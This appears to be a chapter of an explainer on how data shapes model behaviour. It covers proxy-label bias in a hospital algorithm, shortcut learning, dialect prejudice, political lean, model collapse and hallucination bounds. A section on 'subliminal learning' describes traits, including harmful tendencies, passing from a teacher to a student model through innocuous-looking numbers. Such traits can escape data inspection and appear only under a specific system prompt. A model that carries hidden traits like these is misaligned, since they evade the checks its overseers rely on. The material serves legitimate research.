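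Suresh and Guttag use a formalism to explain why more data often fails to help. One function, s, selects people from the population. Two others, r and t, turn their real characteristics and outcomes into the recorded inputs and labels. Collecting more data changes only s, so it can't repair a fault in r or t.

The other three categories of bias arise after data collection. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. For example, the relation between diabetes and HbA1c, a common blood test for it, differs between ethnic groups. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two face benchmarks, so systems that failed on these women still scored well. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, such as setting the length of a prison sentence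 with a tool built to predict reoffending. A later version of the framework, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds learning bias, in which modelling choices widen performance gaps between groups.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

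The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, treatments and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the current year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm showed little racial bias in predicting cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average healthcare costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

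Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Lower costs therefore partly reflected less care rather than less illness, so a model that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' needs. Leaving out race did not prevent this, because the inputs included past treatments and costs, which already reflected the difference in care.

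To estimate the effect, a simulation of a fairer selection replaced the healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in their training labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

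| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, who still accounted for a large part of total spending. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

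Human review corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy for patients' needs too, since records include a condition only after a doctor diagnoses it. If doctors also diagnose Black patients less often, this better label still understates their needs.

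### Shortcuts in correctly labelled data

A dataset can mislead a model even if every label is correct. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and for the neutral hypothesis, that she sells them to help provide for her family. Workers can quickly contradict a premise by adding "not", or write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose that may or may not be true.

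Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses in SNLI without their premises. It chose the correct label for about 67% of examples, twice the rate expected from guessing.

Suppose that "not" appears in 30% of contradictions and in 3% of each of the other two kinds, and that all three kinds are equally common. Then 83% of hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions. Learning this association reduces the average loss on such hypotheses from 1.58 bits to 0.82, so training will favour it. But a model that relies on it will tend to call "The dock is not empty" a contradiction, although the premise implies it.

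This is called shortcut learning. As with the huskies photographed in snow, held-out examples and more data from the same workers would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

The word cues are still there. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of a contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often guess the label from machine-written hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests the models produce similar cues.

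### When a model exaggerates a skew

A model's predictions can also be more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) reported this for models trained on gender-skewed data and called it bias amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) investigated when it happens. The study randomly divided the classes in standard image collections into "positive" and "negative", then inverted more of the negative images than the positive ones. This made inversion a clue to the label, even though it was unrelated to what an image showed.

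Suppose that 70% of inverted images are negative and 30% positive. A model that recognises the contents of every picture will label 30% of the inverted images positive, as in the data. Now suppose the model only partly recognises the contents, using a visual clue that points to the correct class 65% of the time. When the clue points to "positive" for an inverted image, the image is still more likely to be negative, by 56% to 44%. The model is therefore most accurate if it labels every inverted image negative, which increases the 70% bias in the data to 100% in its predictions.

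If the clue is right 80% of the time, it is stronger evidence than the inversion, and the model does best by following it. The model then classifies 38% of the inverted images as positive, so its predictions are less skewed than the data. Whether a model amplifies bias therefore depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class.

Hall and colleagues found that, early in training, models amplified the skew heavily when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and dampened it when the class was easier. There was no amplification when the data had no skew, and almost none when the skew was total, since it could not increase further. Models with very little capacity amplified more, probably because they relied on the easiest cue, and amplification rose again in models with very high capacity.

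The exaggeration here comes from picking the most probable answer, which also hides random label errors. Sampling from accurate probabilities would instead reproduce the 70% rate.

Hall and colleagues found less amplification with very large training sets, so more data can help with this problem. But we can only expect it to reduce the skew in the predictions to the level in the data. As they point out, a model with zero amplification can still be biased.

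### Dialect prejudice in language models

The largest recent test of dialect bias, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), covers 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg prepared 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

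All 19 models judged the African American English versions less professional, and the average share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower. The gap was 69 points for whether the writer seemed educated and about 30 for whether to hire them. Professional tone is partly a matter of social convention, which might explain some of the 77-point gap. The 18-point gap on intelligence, which appeared in 16 of the 19 models, is harder to defend.

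Törnberg also tested biographies that differed only in a first name. All 19 models were more willing to hire people with Black names than people with White names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the kind of discrimination that auditors can easily see, while dialect bias remains. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had found a similar contrast in 12 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted the "matched guise" method from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same content in different dialects. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree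 murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

The same models gave much more favourable descriptions when asked directly about African Americans. Training with human feedback improved these descriptions but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English, but their output was more prejudiced against its speakers, so poor comprehension can't fully explain the prejudice.

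The format of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, and grew further when the dialects were named. This last result seems to conflict with that of Hofmann and colleagues, possibly because they named a racial group rather than a dialect, and developers may have trained their models more carefully on questions about race.

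Two features of web text could produce these results. One is that African American English is under-represented. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately. The other is the attitudes in the text. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that mock the dialect, and argue that developers filter out open racism but have no comparable measures against dialect prejudice.

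*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found signs of both stereotyping and a poor grasp of dialect in ten open models. Abdullah and Orji measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives for a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. With Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely for a roommate, which looks more like a poor grasp of the dialect than a stereotype. But "corrupt" also became more likely for a tenant, and "foreign" for a neighbour. Standard Nigerian English, by contrast, made negative adjectives less likely than standard American English did.

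These effects were small, only modestly larger than the effects of replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how poorly the models predicted a dialect and how negatively they judged it. That figure comes from only four dialects, and a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made some of them unusually easy to predict.

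### Whose opinions do models reflect?

Researchers can compare a model's political opinions directly with its training data if the developer has published both the model and the data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) did this for three open model families (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Most of the text was politically neutral. In the largest sample, 3.8% of documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Across all the datasets, left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, with the highest ratio in a fine-tuning set. When checked against human labels, the classifier used to sort the documents missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so missed documents don't explain the skew.

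Ceron and colleagues then had the models respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the data. Most of the models showed this relation before fine-tuning, which suggests that it comes from pretraining. But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't establish a cause. A stronger test would train the same model on data with a different political balance.

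The political lean measured in current chatbots depends heavily on the test. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post investigation found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, reran the test under conditions its author considered fairer and more realistic, and the large effect shrank to a slight lean to the left.

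Models also match the values of some countries better than others. Earlier work summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the values of GPT models most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later versions closer to its population's values for 71–81% of countries, but did not remove the Western default. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared answers from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The models' answers were generally more individualist than the population's values, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan they were less individualist, and the study concludes that the models reproduced a traditional stereotype. A model may therefore learn what people write about a country instead of what its inhabitants think.

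Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance" to "bias" for such results, because readers often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

### Is an accurate model of an unequal world biased?

Suppose one in twenty image search results for chief executives shows a woman, matching the share among Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. It can be argued that these results are unbiased because they don't depart from the truth. People need accurate figures to detect inequality and track whether it is shrinking. Adjusting predictions can also do harm. Suresh and Guttag accept that making predictions unrelated to group membership might make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex and race can matter for interpreting symptoms. Anyone who adjusts the search results must also choose a new target, such as half or the share of women among managers, and people will disagree about which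 is right. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that measuring bias amplification avoids this choice because it counts only departures from the rates in the data.

Even when trained on accurate data, a model can arguably be called biased because its output affects the world it describes. If a company trains a hiring model on its past decisions, the model learns to reject people from groups the company excluded before, and those rejections enter the next dataset. The predictions may stay accurate partly because people act on them. Image search results can likewise reinforce the idea that executives are men, and Google has changed its results for "CEO" to show more women. Because of effects like these, Suresh and Guttag count historical bias as a source of harm even when the data is perfect, and they want the people affected to help judge how serious it is.

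*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist. Data alone therefore can't identify historical bias, because doing so requires a prior view about which differences between groups are acceptable.

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they want the model to estimate. The hospital algorithm was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost but badly biased as a measure of need, and people could see that need was the relevant quantity without agreeing on a theory of equality. Similarly, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, which is the right figure for a model to give when asked about that share but a poor guide for illustrating a careers brochure. The hard cases arise when a model correctly predicts the intended quantity but acting on the prediction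 prolongs an injustice. People then disagree about what to do with the prediction, and better data would not resolve that disagreement.

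## What happens when models train on text written by models?

A hiring model's decisions become part of the records that the next hiring model learns from. Similarly, language models now train on web pages that earlier models wrote. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, small random errors build up and rare cases disappear, a process researchers call model collapse. Keeping the human-written data in the training set largely prevents this. But a model's text can also pass on its traits to models trained on it, sometimes through examples that look meaningless to a reader.

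### Repeatedly copying a bell curve

The simplest example starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The first model is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as n values drawn at random from the original. Each later model is fitted in the same way to n new values, all drawn from the model before it.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the values and their own mean. That mean lies at the centre of the sample, so the values are slightly closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The fitted variance therefore comes out a little too small:

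expected fitted variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives this as the first step of a more general analysis. Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the expected variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

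Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the 1% loss and keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long series of such factors tends to shrink the result, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original.

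The mean drifts as well. After 100 rounds of the uncorrected procedure, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. Each round's values scatter around the previous round's estimate instead of the true mean, so errors accumulate rather than averaging out as they do in repeated ratings of one essay.

Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% and the mean stays the same, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from the mean drops from 4.6% to 0.1%. The share beyond three standard deviations drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. The entropy of the distribution falls by 0.7 bits.

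Categories behave similarly. A phrase that appears in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent, a model that reproduces only the frequencies in that sample will never write it. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeatedly training such models on the previous model's output must end with one outcome repeated forever, which has an entropy of zero.

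### Language models trained on their predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, then used that model to write another dataset. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

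A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely next tokens. When training used no original data after the first round, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28, or roughly half a bit of extra loss per token. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

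In this experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search leaves out rare phrasings even if the model has learned their frequencies perfectly, so it introduces a bias in every round, in addition to sampling noise.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example and the harsher of the two Wikipedia tests, each new dataset replaced the old one. On the web, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it, by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as many new stories as the original set contained. The table shows the loss of a 9-million-parameter model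 on original stories.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stories replace the old ones | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| New stories replace the old ones, and the dataset grows | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| New stories join the old ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

Adding stories slightly improved the model, but the model also trained for more steps in this comparison. The middle row shows that dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference. Replacement raised the loss far more when the models favoured probable words more strongly in generating text, to 5.82 by round 4 and 9.85 by round 10. The same change had little effect with accumulation.

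Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple linear model. If c is the error after one round, replacement gives an error of c × n after n rounds, because each round adds the same amount of new noise. With accumulation, round i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the data, so its noise adds c/i² to the squared error. The total is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.64c. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

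A model's error can increase even if it stays limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became less common.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. In one earlier study, the error of a face generator doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The study called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team saw it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic, mostly because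 these assume that developers delete all their old data, but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

Later theory has narrowed down when collapse occurs. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that, under full replacement, the bell curve keeps some of its variance only if the size of each round's dataset grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, with accumulation, collapse is avoidable under standard statistical assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions and in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

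Turgeman and Tirer studied what may be the most realistic case, in which fresh real data keeps arriving but the learner can't distinguish it from synthetic data. They proved that with any fixed share of real data, however small, a bell-curve model eventually converges to the truth. If less than half of the new data is synthetic, the error in the mean shrinks at the normal rate, so halving it takes four times as much data. Above half, the error shrinks more slowly, and at 90% synthetic, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

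### How much of the web do machines write?

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an automatic detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages but only 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the total.

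The figure for recent pages is less certain than the overall one. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset of the web. Other estimates are similar or higher. A study described in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, and found evidence that such text reduces the variety of meanings online. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite that found the AI share of new articles had levelled off at around half since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words, so its figure doesn't apply to web pages in general.

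The Pew and Graphite samples contain only English pages, so they exclude anything that machines have translated into other languages.

For new text, these shares are close to the halfway point in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis. Their equations imply that if 35% of new data is synthetic, a learner eventually needs about 3.3 times as much data as it would if all the data were real. If it could identify and discard the synthetic data, it would need only about 1.5 times as much. These multiples are only illustrative, because language is far more complicated than a bell curve. But they show why reliable detection would be valuable even where collapse is not a danger.

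### Why developers use synthetic text on purpose

Synthetic text is cheap to produce, and developers can specify what it should contain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the stories in TinyStories, for example, with vocabulary and plots so simple that models with under 10 million parameters can learn to write coherent English from them.

Developers also use synthetic text for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, often a larger and more expensive one. The student doesn't have to surpass the teacher to be useful. In some forms of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from one sampled token, which removes sampling noise. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that students picked up a teacher's preferences in fewer training steps this way.

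A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gains no new information about the world, but checking the output first can add some. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 57 correct and 4 wrong ones pass, so the filtered set is 93% correct. The improvement comes from information the checker has, such as the right answers or the result of running a program. People who post only a chatbot's better outputs also filter them, though less effectively.

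Selection also has drawbacks. Problems that the model almost never solves will be scarce in the filtered set, so repeated selection can speed up the loss of rare cases unless the developer deliberately keeps some of each kind. Wrong answers that pass the filter may also share a cause, in which case later models will learn them as a bias. Choosing the outputs to which the model assigns the highest probability adds no outside knowledge and further reduces variety.

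### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

Text written by a model can pass on unwanted traits even after filtering. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest without the instruction about owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on this tendency through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

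Owain Evans, whose research group worked on the study, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a 2026 interview that the numbers seem to carry a "fingerprint" of the model. The same parameters produce both a model's opinions about animals and its choice of numbers, so a change in one slightly alters the other. A student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher did and learns to imitate the altered numbers tends to change in the same direction, and so acquires the preference too.

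Part of a biased teacher's fingerprint is how often each number appears in its output. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies and then drew random numbers to match them, which removed any pattern in the order. In small Pythia models, the random numbers still produced 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, so other patterns must matter there.

A slight shift in how often a model writes certain numbers is a statistical bias, and more data makes it easier to detect. Suppose an owl-loving teacher model writes a certain number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. Nobody could notice this in a list of ten numbers. Across 10,000 such lists, the number would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a difference about six times the usual random variation. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that more unique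 examples strengthened subliminal learning, while repeating a small set did not have the same result.

### How far the effect depends on a shared base model

In most experiments with numbers, the trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for a skill. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and training on those answers raised letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 percentage points in a student with the same base model. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

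Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They trained many students under varied settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the results were:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in preference among them |
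|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that restricts how the model can change. Feng and colleagues confirmed this at ordinary data sizes. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. But full fine-tuning could transmit the preference with far more data, and other methods of restricting the model's changes also strengthened the effect. Calling it an artifact therefore seems too dismissive, especially as adapters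 are a common way to fine-tune models with less computation.

### What inspection by eye can miss

Reading the training data can reveal a trait only if the trait leaves traces in the text's meaning. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions, and training on those answers can pass the preference even to unrelated models. Human readers and language models can often find subtle signs of the preference in the answers. Number lists contain no such signs, and a judge who looks at one example at a time can't see a shift in frequencies across thousands. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences also passed through eight other kinds of training task after keyword filters and GPT-4.1 had screened the data. The paper's own detection method, however, could identify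 and prevent the transfer.

Tests of the student model can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of answers about its favourite animal, compared with 1% under Qwen's usual instruction. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers.

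Developers who use synthetic data therefore need to record which model wrote it and to test that model as well as its text. They can also choose a teacher model from a different family than the student's and compare the student with one trained on an unaltered teacher's output. Most of the evidence so far concerns simple traits such as favourite animals, so it is unclear how reliably more complex values would pass from teacher to student through data that looks clean.

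## How does false text become false knowledge?

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it learns common misconceptions along with facts. Even a model trained only on true text can state falsehoods, because predicting text well requires it to produce plausible statements about things it has never seen. Later training corrects many popular errors, but a few hundred misleading documents can change a model's behaviour if nothing else in the data contradicts them.

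### Repeating common errors

If most web pages that answer a health question repeat a myth, a model that picks the most probable answer will repeat it too. In the same way, a classifier trained on the mislabelled huskies labels huskies in snow as wolves.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model learns from false text in its training data, from ordinary mistakes. GPT-3 made an ordinary mistake when it gave 1,241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned more from its data would get this right, but it would also be better at reproducing the myths in that data.

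"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was acceptable. The best model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, given an instruction that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

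Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" was that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

The test was partly biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But truthfulness also fell with size in the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the filtering. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so size was a disadvantage mainly on questions about misconceptions.

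That pattern has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update to the benchmark, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance at choosing between a correct answer and a common wrong one. It attributed much of this to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-trained models scored well above base models (those with pretraining only) of similar general ability.

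Base models also seem to improve with size now, which post-training can't explain. Larger models may be better at recognising when a question calls for a fact instead of folklore. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so some models may have trained on them. High scores also need some caution because Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy from surface features such as negation and length, without using the questions.

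### Falsehoods from true text

Removing every false sentence from the training data would not make a base model truthful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

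A birthday is an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person reveals it. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 birthday statements, all of them true. Of these, 800 are about people who appear several times, such as Einstein, and 200 are about people who appear only once. If we remove one statement at random and look for the same person in the other 999, we will fail 20% of the time. So the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

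A model that predicts such text well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements about people absent from its training data. If it assigned them none, its loss would be infinite as soon as one of them appeared. But it has no information about their birthdays, so it does best by spreading that probability evenly over 365 dates. When it generates a statement about one of these people, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so its overall error rate on birthdays is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

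The model may have memorised the 200 single mentions perfectly. They matter because they show how many other people the text has left out.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for questions and answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that give the data's only answer to a question, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. With only 1,000, it gives no useful lower bound. They also show that some calibrated model has an error rate only slightly above s, so the bound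 is nearly the best possible for large N.

### Why generating is harder than judging

The birthday result follows from a more general one, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones, and use a language model to sort them. We accept a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

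error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − T/F − δ

where T is the number of possible true statements.

Sorting statements into true and false can go wrong in two ways, and both imply errors in generated text. For example, if we wrongly accept a tenth of all F false statements, the model gives each of these a probability above 1/F, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it writes.

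If we wrongly reject a tenth of the true statements, those statements make up a tenth of real text, and a calibrated model must give low-probability statements about the same total probability. True statements can account for little of it, because few of them are in this group and each has a probability of at most 1/F. Most of it must therefore go to false statements. The two kinds of sorting error add up, and the factor of 2 appears because each applies to only half of the mixture.

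Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model assigns too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities will lower its loss.

### How general is the result?

The bound applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text poorly. Post-training can move a model partway toward this behavior. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. One biography is a very small test, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that every language model must make things up.

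The assumptions about facts are also restrictive. An earlier bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), requires a calibrated model and a particular kind of training distribution, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of this bound becomes vacuous when the body of text is large enough. The 2025 theorem avoids that problem because its sampling term shrinks as N grows, but it still assumes facts with no pattern. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model can often guess a person's native language from their name, which makes it right more often but also leads it to rely on stereotypes.

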